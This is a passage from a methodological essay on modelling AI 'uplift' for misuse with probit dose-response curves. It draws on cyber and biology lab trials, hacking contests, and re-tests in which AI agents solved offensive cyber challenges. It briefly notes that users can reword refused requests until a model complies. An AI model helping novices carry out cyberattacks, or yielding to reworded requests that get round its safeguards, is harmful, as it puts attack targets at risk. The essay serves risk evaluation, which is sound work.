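In June 2026, four of the RAND researchers published a follow-up to their trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model write and run commands on a computer. It solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the trial's participants had failed to solve. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

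| | RAND trial | RAND re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Software | Chatbots | Claude Code, an agent |
| Person's role | Carried out the attack, with advice from the chatbot | Gave simple instructions and dealt with stuck processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours for the harder challenges | Less than an hour for each challenge |
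| Comparison | AI arm and control arm | No control arm |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |

The re-test used newer models, let software act on their output, and left the person much less to do, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, researchers could run the 2025 models in an agent or give participants the 2026 models as chatbots. More help could come from a better model or from handing over more of the work, which complicates any attempt to put "AI help" on a single horizontal axis.

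The change in the person's role may be especially important. The computer-based biology trial and the medical trial both suggest that people fail to use much of a model's ability when they have to question a chatbot and act on its answers. An agent can read the results of its own commands and try again, so the novice doesn't have to interpret them.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of the challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is plausible, since the instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, but the re-test measured the agent's performance, not that of a sample of novices. Some novices might fail to install the program, give it a poor goal or not notice when it had stalled. A new trial could measure how often this happens. It might need only the easier part of the original design, because the agent would do most of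 the technical work.

The cost and time figures may also be slightly too low. The researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a finding about attackers, who could exploit systems that someone else had already broken into, but it also means that at least one run did not start where a trial participant would have.

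If agents solve every challenge, the challenges can no longer measure how much better one agent is than another. A 100% success rate has no finite probit value, so it would show only that the tested level of help lies somewhere on the probit curve's upper flat part. Newer systems have made this problem worse. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, by December 2026, two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network that AISI had hardened, with no planted attack route. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include active defenders.

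### What competitions add

Hacking competitions have many more participants than uplift trials. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025. People supervised the AI teams' agents, and all teams faced the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box runs such contests and sells cybersecurity training for people and AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

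Eighty-seven of the AI teams (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the human teams (46%). Hack The Box gives the AI teams' percentage as 73.3%. The risk ratio is about 1.6, but Hack The Box's headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times higher for AI teams.

The two numbers differ because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if AI raised the solve rate from 1% to 5% on one challenge and from 50% to 60% on another, the ratios would be 5 and 1.2, with an average of 3.1. But the average solve rate would rise only from 25.5% to 32.5%, a ratio of 1.27. Using 3.2 as a general multiplier for attackers' success assumes that it applies equally to easy and hard targets.

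The solve rates are more useful for a dose-response curve. On the "very easy" challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human teams 19.1%. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The risk ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.4, but the probit shift is about 0.7 in both cases, which is consistent with a constant shift between the groups. But two difficulty levels are a weak test, and the harder challenges fit less well. A constant shift should produce larger ratios as baseline success rates fall, yet Hack The Box's average ratio drops from 3.89 on medium challenges to 2.97 on hard ones. The AI teams also left three challenges unsolved.

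The more serious problem is that teams chose whether to enter with AI. Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison" but does not describe any random assignment. Teams that set up an agent for a three-day contest may be more skilled or committed than typical human teams, many of which may have entered casually. This could explain the entire gap in the share of teams that solved at least one challenge. Suppose that 80% of committed teams and 30% of casual teams solve at least one, with or without AI. If 85% of the AI teams and 32% of the human teams are committed, then 72.5% of the AI teams and 46% of the human teams will solve at least one, as observed.

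Nobody knows whether the real mix of teams was anything like this, and self-selection could also work in the other direction if the best hackers preferred to compete without AI. With about 1,000 teams, the interval around the gap is already fairly narrow, but even a larger sample would not show how much of the gap is due to AI, because the two kinds of team may differ in other ways too.

Preparation can vary greatly even among AI teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that in an earlier contest, one team spent about 500 hours building its own system, while another spent 17 hours adapting instructions for existing tools. An AI's ranking also depends on its human opponents. Anthropic reports that Claude finished 297th of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%, in a March 2025 contest aimed at high-school students. But 3,927 of those teams solved nothing,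 and among the rest Claude was in the top 5%.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 business contest had accounts for AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. The company acknowledges that this does not prove that agents caused the better results. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner. Across the whole contest, agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, which suggests that people still did most of the credited work, although an agent could have helped a teammate whose own account submitted the flag.

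Self-selection also affects comparisons between skill levels. In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. This pattern resembles RAND's tentative finding that novices gain more, but RAND sorted people into skill tiers, whereas Hack The Box grouped teams by their rank in the contest itself. A team could reach the top 5% because AI had helped it, so the ranking does not measure skill independently of AI. The ratio also has less room to rise among teams that solve most of the challenges.

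The results conflict on which skill level gains more speed from AI. RAND's estimates suggest a larger gain for novices, while Hack The Box reports that, by median time, AI teams were 1.4 times faster overall and 4.1 times faster in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes AI teams as marginally slower on average across all teams that solved a challenge. Both could be correct if a few AI teams took a very long time, which would raise the mean but barely affect the median.

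NeuroGrid took place in late 2025, while the RAND trial was running, and still helps show what was possible with AI at the time. The best AI team solved 32 of 36 professional-grade challenges using agents with human supervision. Its members were probably far more skilled than RAND's novices, and the challenges were different. But the result suggests that RAND's participants struggled partly because they had chatbots instead of agents, and that the newer models were not the only reason the re-test succeeded.

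## What could serve as the dose?

A two-arm trial records whether each participant had access to AI but not how much help they received, as if Martin had recorded which aphids he sprayed but not the concentration of rotenone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing such a trial as estimating the effect of a particular AI system on a particular outcome, for a particular population, compared with a particular alternative. All four are labels, so none provides a number to plot on the horizontal axis of a dose-response curve.

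A modeller can still write access as a number, with 0 for the control arm and 1 for the AI arm. The slope b is then the probit shift between the arms. But coding the arms as 0 and 10 would fit the data equally well, and a dose of 0.5 or 2 would have no defined meaning, so the curve could not predict the effect of any level of help that the trial had not tested.

A useful dose must meet three requirements. Researchers must be able to measure it in a trial, more of it should make success more likely, and a dose of zero should mean having no AI, so that the curve starts at the baseline success rate. None of the five candidates below clearly meets all three.

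| Candidate | Can a trial measure it? | Should more of it mean more success? | Is there a meaningful zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Yes, from computer logs | Only if the extra help is good | Yes, no use at all |
| Benchmark score | Yes, by testing the model separately | Probably, if the benchmark resembles the task | No, since even a model that scores 0% may affect what people do |
| General capability index | Yes, if each participant uses one known model | Probably, but the link is looser | No, the starting point of the scale is arbitrary |
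| Accuracy of advice | Yes, but experts have to grade the advice | Yes, this has the most direct link to success | No, advice that is always wrong is worse than none |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes, researchers can choose the setting | Probably, if safeguards withhold useful help | Yes, if "no AI" is the lowest level, but the gaps between levels are unknown |

### Amount of use

The amount of use is the closest equivalent to a quantity of poison. Software can log the number of messages a participant sends or the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a conversation. A dose of zero is also meaningful, because a participant who never opens the AI has only the resources of the control arm.

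In the Active Site trial, participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues tested whether people who used more tokens per session were more likely to succeed at cell culture, which they chose because too few people had succeeded at the harder tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session was associated with an odds ratio for success of 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73. The number of images that participants uploaded did not predict success either. Hong and colleagues conclude that heavier users did not perform better, which they say "argues against a simple dose-response relationship" between access and outcomes.

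The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The best estimate is that heavier users did somewhat better, but the interval is very wide. For a participant with the AI arm's average 69% chance of success, one more standard deviation of use could go with a chance of anywhere from 61% to 86%. Having access to AI at all had an odds ratio of about 1.8 on this task. If each additional standard deviation of use had the same true odds ratio, an analysis with this much sampling error would find a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time.

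In the same trial, participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.91 across both arms and an interval that excluded 1. Within the AI arm alone, the odds ratio was almost the same, 1.84, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 3.62, which includes 1. The AI arm was too small to confirm a relationship that was detected in the whole trial, so the lack of a confirmed relationship for token use in that arm is weak evidence that none exists.

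A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would not remove the bias that arises because participants chose how much to use the AI. People who are struggling may ask more questions, just as sicker patients often take more medicine. Suppose that heavy use raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% for able participants and from 40% to 55% for weaker ones. If 40 of 50 able participants are light users and 40 of 50 weaker participants are heavy users, 72% of light users will succeed, compared with 62% of heavy users, even though heavy use helps both groups. The bias could instead exaggerate the benefit of heavy use if keen participants both ask more questions and practise more. Participants also worked on several tasks in parallel, so a person's average use per session probably includes many conversations unrelated to cell culture.

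Researchers could deal with the second problem by assigning the amount of use at random. One arm might be limited to five messages a day and another to 20, while a third had no limit. Participants in the Active Site trial sent 23 messages a day on average, so a limit of five would probably restrict many of them. Some people would use less than their allowance, but the allowance would still be a dose that the researchers had set.

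Token count would work as the dose only for comparing different amounts of help from the same AI system. A thousand tokens of correct advice help more than a thousand tokens of errors, and an agent can produce many tokens while the person does nothing. Estimating how much more dangerous next year's model will be requires a dose that can put different models on one axis.

### Benchmark scores and capability indices

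The dose could be the model's benchmark score, which some risk models already use to estimate uplift. The score describes the model alone, so researchers can measure it without recruiting anyone, and it stays the same however participants use the model. If researchers also assign models at random, the score of the model each participant gets will not depend on how able or motivated they are.

A model with a higher benchmark score should help people more, but the connection can be weak. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed most virologists on written questions when the Active Site trial began, yet the trial found no clear benefit on its primary endpoint. Also, once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a better model cannot score much higher, even if it would help people more. According to METR's post on the trial, models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

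A general index can keep rising after models have mastered any one benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. However, a model could gain points by improving at mathematics without getting better at helping a novice keep cells alive. The post for METR notes that many benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields, which is some reason to expect a general index to track the relevant ability too. But that correlation is between tests of models, and is only weak evidence of how well people use the models.

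Neither kind of score has an obvious value for the control arm, which has no model to test. A modeller who gave the control arm a score of zero would have to justify it. Zero on an index is an arbitrary point, like zero degrees Celsius. A benchmark score of zero means that a model got every question wrong, and access to such a model could help, mislead or distract someone doing a different task.

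The score we give the control arm affects the predictions. In the invented trial from earlier, 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm succeed. Suppose the AI scores 40 on some benchmark. If we give the control arm a score of 0, a probit curve through the two points predicts that 27% of people would succeed with a model that scores 60. If we instead give it a score of 20, reasoning that internet searches help about as much as a model with that score, the prediction is 34%. We can't tell from the trial's data which score is right for the control arm.

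One way to give the control arm a score is to test people instead of models. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without AI on the same benchmarks, which puts both arms on the same scale. Experts without AI also have scores on four of the benchmarks. However, the AI arm's scores are themselves a result of having AI, and they mix the quality of the help with the ability of the person receiving it. A curve that used test scores as the dose would show whether people who do well on a written test also do well at the task. That may be worth knowing, but it would not show how success changes with the strength of the model.

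Another solution is to leave the control arm off the dose axis, report its success rate separately, and fit the curve only to people with AI. Estimating a slope then requires at least two AI arms with models of different strength, and checking whether a straight line fits the probit values requires at least three.

### When participants mix several models

Capability measures also require knowing which model each participant used. In the largest trials, participants could choose among several models. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models or use several at once, and OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the tokens, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. Two models were added during the trial: GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. Aguirre and colleagues also tested several models in one AI arm.

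The dose in these trials is therefore a mixture. A modeller could average the models' scores, weighted by how much a participant used each one, but participants chose their own mix, so the average would be confounded in the same way as token counts. It may also misrepresent the effect of using several models, because someone who puts the same question to two models and compares the answers may do better than with either model alone, or may pick the wrong answer and do worse.

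Using the score of the strongest available model as the dose would be simpler, but few participants may have used that model. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and only 11% of participants used it.

A single model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If all participants get an update at the same time, the comparison between arms can remain fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If only some get it, people in the same arm receive different treatments. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version for the length of a study, which would also keep the dose constant.

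### Accuracy of the advice

Accurate advice should help people more directly than a high score on a general test. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the Active Site conversations suggests that wrong advice was one reason AI did not help with cloning, and that newer models give better advice. If inaccurate advice is what limits novices, their success should rise as accuracy improves.

Measuring accuracy takes much more work than counting tokens. Experts have to read the conversations, decide what the right answer was and check what the participant did with the model's advice. In the post for METR, one of the trial's researchers lists searching hundreds of pages for wrong advice as an unsolved problem in running such studies. Experts would also need to decide which errors matter. If a task depends on three decisions, a model that gets one of them wrong but makes 20 correct minor remarks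 is over 90% accurate by a simple count, yet a participant who follows its advice will fail.

A model that is always wrong would probably leave people worse off than the control arm, whose members can find correct information online. The accuracy at which AI makes no difference is therefore above zero, roughly where its advice is as good as what people would otherwise have found. Researchers could estimate that point by applying the same grading to the choices that control participants made from websites and videos. The control arm would then have a dose measured on the same scale as the AI arm's, which neither a benchmark nor an index can provide.

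Accuracy also depends partly on the person, because clear questions tend to get better answers. A capable participant might receive more accurate advice and also be more likely to succeed for other reasons. To separate the model's accuracy from the participant's ability, researchers could collect questions that novices asked in an earlier trial, including the badly written ones, and put the same set to every model. Each model's score would describe the advice a typical novice would get from it. This benchmark, built from the trial's own tasks, is probably the best available measure for ordering models before a new trial begins. It would still miss some of what matters in a real conversation, such as whether the model asks for missing information or notices that the novice has misunderstood.

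### Safeguards on or off

Researchers can easily control whether safeguards are on, and can assign the setting at random. They could order three conditions by the help available, from no AI to AI with safeguards to AI without them. But coding these conditions as 0, 1 and 2 assumes that removing safeguards adds as much help as providing a safeguarded model does, and nobody has shown that.

"Safeguards on" is also not a fixed dose, because the same setting can restrict people by very different amounts. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. We cannot tell from these figures whose safeguards were stronger, because the tasks, models and measures all differed.

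The share of requests that a model answers would be a more informative dose, with a natural zero for a model that refuses everything. But even this share depends on how persistent users are, because someone who rewords a request until the model complies loses time but may end up with the same information as someone who was never refused.

Safeguards may therefore work better as a second variable than as the dose. If a trial gave two arms the same model, one with safeguards and one without, a modeller could estimate how much the safeguards reduce the model's help. A modeller cannot estimate this by comparing the Active Site trial, which had no safety classifiers, with the RAND trial, because the first took place in a laboratory and the second on a computer network.

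### Does a re-test supply a second dose?

Researchers have also tested newer models on old tasks. After the RAND trial, Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could solve all of its challenges, including those that nearly every participant had failed. The 2026 agents might therefore count as a larger dose than the 2025 chatbots.

The main argument for placing agents on the same dose scale as chatbots is that the tasks did not change. Results from different trials are hard to put on one curve because a higher success rate may reflect an easier task, and re-testing the same tasks rules that out. Someone assessing risk may also not care who does the work. If an unskilled person can install an agent and get a result that a chatbot could not help them reach, they have received more help in the sense that matters to a victim. Agents could then be at the far end of a scale from doing everything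 oneself to delegating everything.

However, the re-test changed how the AI was used as well as the strength of the model. The 2025 participants had to understand advice and act on it, while the 2026 agent acted on its own output. A toxicologist would not fit a single curve to results from insects sprayed with a weak solution and others injected with a strong one, because the method of delivery affects the response. Using the agent's result would require a scale for how much of the work is delegated to the AI as well as one for the strength of the model, and no trial has established either.

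Using agent runs also changes what the vertical axis measures. In the tolerance reading of a probit curve, the response is the share of people for whom a given dose is enough. Repeated runs by an agent measure how reliably the agent succeeds. Any variation between runs comes from the software and the target, so it doesn't show how much help different people need.

Even a re-test with human participants would need a new control arm. People become more experienced with AI over time, and ordinary internet tools increasingly include it, so the old control arm's success rate might no longer be the right baseline. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a second study with the same people six months later would be difficult to compare with the first because the world would have changed. People who took part in the first trial would also already know the tasks.

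The re-test by Sperisen and colleagues is best treated as strong evidence that the available help has increased, but not as a second point on the curve for chatbots. The laboratory reanalysis does not supply a second point either. It shows that newer models give more accurate advice, which could be a higher dose, but no novices have used that advice in a laboratory, so there is no response to plot. To supply a second dose, a re-test would have to give newer models, in the same form as before, to new participants from a similar population, alongside a new control arm.

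### A trial with several AI arms

Testing the models at the same time would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a control arm or to one of several AI arms, each with a single model of known strength. Everyone would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and nobody could switch models. The AI arms would all use chatbots or all use agents, so that model strength was the only planned difference between them.

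Economists have already used this design for ordinary work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomized 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. The dose was the amount of computation used to train the model, and each tenfold increase made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, which suggests that a curve for misuse might also need different slopes for different skill levels.

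A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), applied the design to consulting, data analysis and management tasks, again with 13 models and a control group. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 6.3% reduction in the time taken. The paper also found that users tended to stop once the result was good enough, so their work showed only part of a stronger model's ability. This limit might matter less for a task with a pass-or-fail endpoint, because an attacker whose attempt has failed cannot settle for the result. But novices may still be unable to use everything a stronger model offers, in which case the curve would flatten as models improved.

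These studies show that the design is practical, but they do not provide a curve for misuse. They measured speed and quality rather than the probability of success, and their participants were doing familiar work. Training computation is also an incomplete measure of a model's strength, since better methods can produce a stronger model with the same computation. The results are stated per tenfold increase in computation, which is a logarithmic scale, so the control arm would again need separate treatment.

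A misuse trial could reasonably start with four AI arms and a control arm. Before the trial, researchers could rank the four models by how accurately they answer a fixed set of novices' questions about harmless stand-in tasks. If participants' success rates rose steadily with accuracy, and the probit values lay close to a straight line, the result would support using accuracy as the dose. If success rates did not rise, or a model with less accurate advice helped people more, the researchers would need another measure.

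The choice of models would matter as much as their number. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so four successive releases might rank in the same order on every candidate measure. The trial then could not show which measure best explains success. Researchers could include models whose strengths differ, such as one that scores high on general capability but gives poor advice on the trial's tasks. If that model helped novices very little, the accuracy of advice would be a better dose than general capability.

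Giving each model its own arm also requires more participants, or leaves fewer in each arm. Adding a model is as easy as the post for METR suggests only if all participants choose from the same menu, and a longer menu makes the mixture of models they use more complicated.

The post also suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people and adds new models as developers release them. Such a trial could spread the cost over several years and supply a new dose with each release. It would need a control arm throughout, because each new model's users should be compared with controls recruited at the same time. Keeping one older model in the trial would help separate improvements in AI from improvements in people's ability to use it. If the success rate with that older model rose from one year to the next while the control arm's stayed the same, the likely explanation would be that people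 had learned to use AI better.

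## How does a trial result become a point on a probit curve?

A modeller takes the share of participants in each arm who reached the endpoint and converts it to a probit value. Each arm then becomes one point, with its dose on the horizontal axis and its probit value on the vertical axis. The Active Site trial is a good example because it has several endpoints with very different success rates. Its only dose is access to AI, coded here as 0 for the control arm and 1 for the AI arm.

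### From success rates to probit values

In cell culture, the control arm's success rate of 55.3% has a probit value of 0.13, and the AI arm's 68.8% has a probit value of 0.49. The probit shift is 0.49 − 0.13 = 0.36.

The table applies the same steps to each endpoint that Hong and colleagues reported. All the shifts have wide margins of error.

| Endpoint | Control arm | Probit value | AI arm | Probit value | Probit shift |
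|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | −1.51 | 5.2% | −1.63 | −0.12 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 0.76 | 81.8% | 0.91 | +0.15 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 0.13 | 68.8% | 0.49 | +0.36 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | −0.90 | 15.6% | −1.01 | −0.11 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | −1.18 | 18.2% | −0.91 | +0.27 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | −1.51 | 10.4% | −1.26 | +0.25 |

A larger probit shift can come with a smaller gain in percentage points. AI access raised success by 4.2 points in micropipetting and 3.8 points in RNA quantification, but the probit shift was larger for RNA quantification because its success rates were closer to zero. Finney, who called this shift the mean probit difference, warned that one unit of it corresponds to different numbers of percentage points at different places on the scale. He also quoted a 1943 warning that people who transform their data may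 start to treat the transformed numbers as the real object of study. A modeller should therefore convert any prediction back into a percentage.

The shift also depends on whom the researchers count. Two of the 77 people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without using the AI tools, so their dose was zero. Four people in the control arm later said they had occasionally used AI to study, so their dose was slightly above zero. Counting only the participants who attended nearly all the sessions raises the shift for cell culture from 0.36 to 0.51. The higher figure may be closer to the effect of using AI throughout the trial, but leaving out the dropouts makes it less reliable.

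### Why two points cannot test the curve

A probit curve, P = Φ(a + b·x), has two unknowns. With the arms coded as 0 and 1, a is the control arm's probit value and b is the probit shift, so the curve for cell culture is

P = Φ(0.13 + 0.36·x)

and it passes exactly through both results. So does the curve for the core sequence, P = Φ(−1.51 − 0.12·x), on which more AI help means less success. The perfect fit is not evidence for either curve, because any two success rates between 0% and 100% would produce one.

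To test whether a curve fits, an experimenter needs more doses than unknowns. Martin's aphid test had five doses of rotenone, so after estimating the two unknowns, a and b, Finney had three spare pieces of information, or degrees of freedom. He could use them to check whether the results were further from the curve than chance would explain. A trial with two arms has no degrees of freedom left for this check.

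The missing test matters when someone uses the curve to predict the effect of a stronger model. Suppose the dose had a proper unit and a new model supplied a dose of 2. The curve for cell culture predicts that 80% of people would succeed. But the trial's results fit equally well with a curve that rises from 55% to 69% at a dose of 1 and then stays flat, which would be the true curve if AI had already given all the help it can at that dose.

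The median dose, −a/b, also makes little sense here. It is about −0.4 for cell culture, because more than half of the participants succeeded without AI, and about −13 for the core sequence, because the fitted curve slopes downwards. A negative dose is impossible. For virus production, the median dose is a little over 4, which is possible, but this estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the only dose tested.

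### Separating AI's effect from the baseline

If the dose is on a logarithmic scale, a modeller has to add the baseline separately. Toxicologists do this with a term c, the share of insects that would die without any poison:

P = c + (1 − c)·Φ(a + b·x)

For an uplift trial, c is the share of people who would succeed without AI. The remaining share, 1 − c, would fail without it, and Φ(a + b·x) is the proportion of these people for whom the AI's help is enough. Rearranging the formula isolates that proportion:

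Φ(a + b·x) = (P − c)/(1 − c)

Toxicologists call this Abbott's formula because Abbott (1925) used it in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* to correct the results of insecticide tests. Finney points out that two other researchers had used it a year earlier.

One of Finney's examples concerns grain beetles sprayed with derris root, a source of rotenone. Of 129 beetles given a spray containing no derris, 21 were dead or badly affected, and he took the baseline to be 17%. At the lowest concentration of one root, 46% were dead or badly affected. The formula gives (0.46 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17) = 0.35, so the poison affected about 35% of the beetles that would otherwise have survived unharmed.

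For cell culture, the same calculation gives

(0.688 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) = 0.30

so AI enabled about 30% of the people who would otherwise have failed to succeed. For the core sequence, it gives

(0.052 − 0.066)/(1 − 0.066) = −0.015

A proportion cannot be negative, so this result has no probit value. The formula assumes that everyone who would succeed without AI would also succeed with it, so P should never fall below c. The negative result could mean that this assumption is wrong, but it could easily be due to chance, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence.

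Negative values also occur in insecticide tests, usually at low doses. Finney advised keeping them in the calculation, even though they have no meaning by themselves, because dropping them would give the other batches too much influence on the curve. In a test with several doses, the other results help to correct the error, but a trial with a single AI arm has no other results to use.

The correction also adds a third unknown, c. For cell culture, the control arm fixes c at 0.553, and the AI arm fixes a + b·x at about −0.52, the probit value of 0.30. But many pairs of a and b give −0.52 at a single dose, so the slope b could be steep or shallow. Estimating b would require a second AI arm with a different dose.

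Finney's version of the formula assumes that natural deaths and deaths from the poison are independent. This may be reasonable for insects, which can die of causes unrelated to how well they resist the poison, but it is less reasonable for people, because someone with good laboratory skills is more likely to succeed both with and without AI. The 30% would then describe the weaker participants, and AI might have been enough for a larger share of the whole group.

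If the dose has a meaningful zero, the ordinary curve without c avoids this assumption. On that curve, people who succeed unaided are those who need the least help, at one end of a single range of tolerances. This seems to describe skill better than assuming two unrelated routes to success.

A high baseline also makes the AI arm less informative about the corrected curve, because most of its successes would have happened anyway. By Finney's weighting formula, the 77 people in the AI arm give about as much information about the 30% figure as 15 people would if nobody could succeed unaided. This holds even if the baseline is known exactly, which it isn't. *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data* (Rosenheim and Hoy, 1989) criticizes researchers who apply Abbott's formula but keep the margin of error from before the correction, which makes the corrected result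 look more reliable than it is.

### Putting several tasks in one model

Results from different tasks cannot simply go on the same curve, even though one task gives only two points. Comparing the control arm's result from cell culture (55.3%) with the AI arm's result from the core sequence (5.2%) would give a probit shift of −1.76, and AI would seem to greatly reduce success. Comparing the control arm's result from the core sequence (6.6%) with the AI arm's result from cell culture (68.8%) would give a shift of +2.00. The participants and AI models are the same in both calculations, so the difference between the shifts comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

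Researchers are unlikely to make this mistake within one trial, but combining trials can have the same effect. If they tested an older model on an easy task and a newer model on a hard one, a single curve through the results could slope downwards even if the newer model helped people more.

The solution is to give each task its own intercept:

P_j(x) = Φ(a_j + b·x)

Here j identifies the task, and a_j is the probit value of its baseline, so an easier task has a higher a_j. All tasks share the slope b, so the model plots as parallel lines of probit value against dose, one for each task. Each task needs its own intercept because the control arm's probit values for the five tasks range from −1.51 to 0.76, a spread more than six times the largest shift.

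Finney used the same kind of model to compare two derris roots. From results Martin had published in 1940, covering nine concentrations in all and a control group, he estimated a common slope of 2.80. When he let the slopes differ, they were 2.83 and 2.76, a difference well within what chance would produce. He could therefore conclude that the first root was 57% as potent as the second at every level of response.

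For the five laboratory tasks, the model has six unknowns (five intercepts and a slope) and ten success rates to estimate them from. A simple calculation that gives more weight to the more precise shifts puts the common slope at about 0.19. The five shifts differ from this figure by no more than chance would explain, but they are so imprecise that the test could miss sizeable differences between tasks. The fit is not close for cloning, where the model gives success rates of about 15% without AI and 20% with it, while the observed rates were 18% and 16%.

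The model now has four degrees of freedom, but they mainly test whether the lines are parallel. Every task still has only two doses, so the data cannot show whether each line is straight.

A common slope assumes that the same AI help produces the same probit shift on every task. In terms of tolerance, it assumes that people vary as much in the amount of help they need on one task as on another. This is doubtful for the Active Site trial, where the AI often gave wrong advice about the DNA needed for cloning but seemed to help with cell culture. Finney saw no reason to expect a simple relationship between the curves of two poisons that act in completely different ways. Choosing the right DNA and keeping cells healthy may differ enough for the same caution to apply.

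A less strict model lets each task have its own slope but assumes the slopes vary around a shared average. Hong and colleagues used essentially this model in their pooled analysis, but with a logistic curve instead of a probit curve. They compared how well four versions predicted left-out results. The two that allowed for differences in participants' skill scored −309 and −311, while the two that did not scored −363 and −365 (higher is better). Allowing for skill therefore improved the predictions a lot, but sharing information about AI's effect between tasks made little difference.

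Skill matters because the success rates for all five tasks come from the same 153 people. Someone who succeeded at one was more likely to succeed at another, so the ten success rates are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A modeller can add a term u_i for the skill of person i:

P_ij(x) = Φ(a_j + b·x + u_i)

This changes the meaning of b, which now describes the shift for one person instead of the shift in a group's success rate. If skill follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the individual shift is √(1 + τ²) times the group shift. With τ = 1, a group shift of 0.19 corresponds to an individual shift of 0.27. A modeller who applies the individual shift to a whole group's success rate will overstate the effect.

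Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the shift of 0.27 for virus production includes some of AI's benefit in cell culture. Among people who had succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 in the AI arm (26%) and 9 of 42 in the control arm (21%) produced virus, a shift of only 0.16. This comparison is also imperfect, because AI may have helped some less able people reach the virus task.

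The core sequence does not belong in the joint model as a sixth task, because including it would count three of the other tasks twice and because a sequence need not have the same shift as its parts. For example, suppose three independent tasks each have a baseline success rate of 40% and AI shifts each by 0.36 on the probit scale. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 16%, which is a shift of a little over 0.5.

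Even the same task may need a different intercept in a different trial. In one series of insecticide tests that Finney analysed, the poisons were on average about 60% more potent in July 1939 than in June 1938. He advised experimenters to expect the average tolerance to change much more between occasions than the slope does. People recruited in another city or year may differ at least as much, so each trial should contribute its own control arm as well as its AI arm.

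### Scores and partial progress

The conversion works only for the share of people who succeed, not for average scores such as the 0.64 and 0.37 in Anthropic's 2026 study of written plans. An average of 0.64 could mean that 64% of people wrote perfect plans and everyone else scored zero, or that everyone wrote a plan worth 64% of the marks. Converting the two averages would give a probit shift of 0.69, nearly twice the shift for cell culture, but it would not measure a change in the share of people who succeed.

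A probit curve can be fitted to average scores, but it then predicts an average score, not a probability of success. In Finney's example, honeybees drank sugar solution containing different concentrations of lime sulphur, which repels them. At one concentration, the bees took an average of 35 mg from each honeycomb cell, about 41% of the estimated maximum. An S-shaped curve fitted the averages reasonably well, but the 41% described how much the bees drank, not the share of bees that drank. The margins of error also have to be calculated from the variation between individual measurements, because the usual formula for a proportion does not apply.

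To get a success rate from graded plans, researchers could choose a pass mark before the trial and count the people who reach it. They would need the individual scores, since the averages don't show how many people passed. They would also need a reason to think a plan above the pass mark would work. Finney considered this kind of conversion very wasteful because it ignores how far above or below the mark each result falls.

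An ordinal model, which deals with ordered stages, wastes less. It gives each stage of a task its own intercept:

P(reaching stage k or later) = Φ(a_k + b·x)

Later stages have lower intercepts because fewer people reach them. Hong and colleagues used the logistic version of this model to analyse the steps within each task. The model assumes that AI has the same effect at every stage, measured on the probit scale or, in the logistic version, the logit scale.

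The trial's results for intermediate milestones, chosen beforehand as measures of partial success, give some idea of whether this assumption holds.

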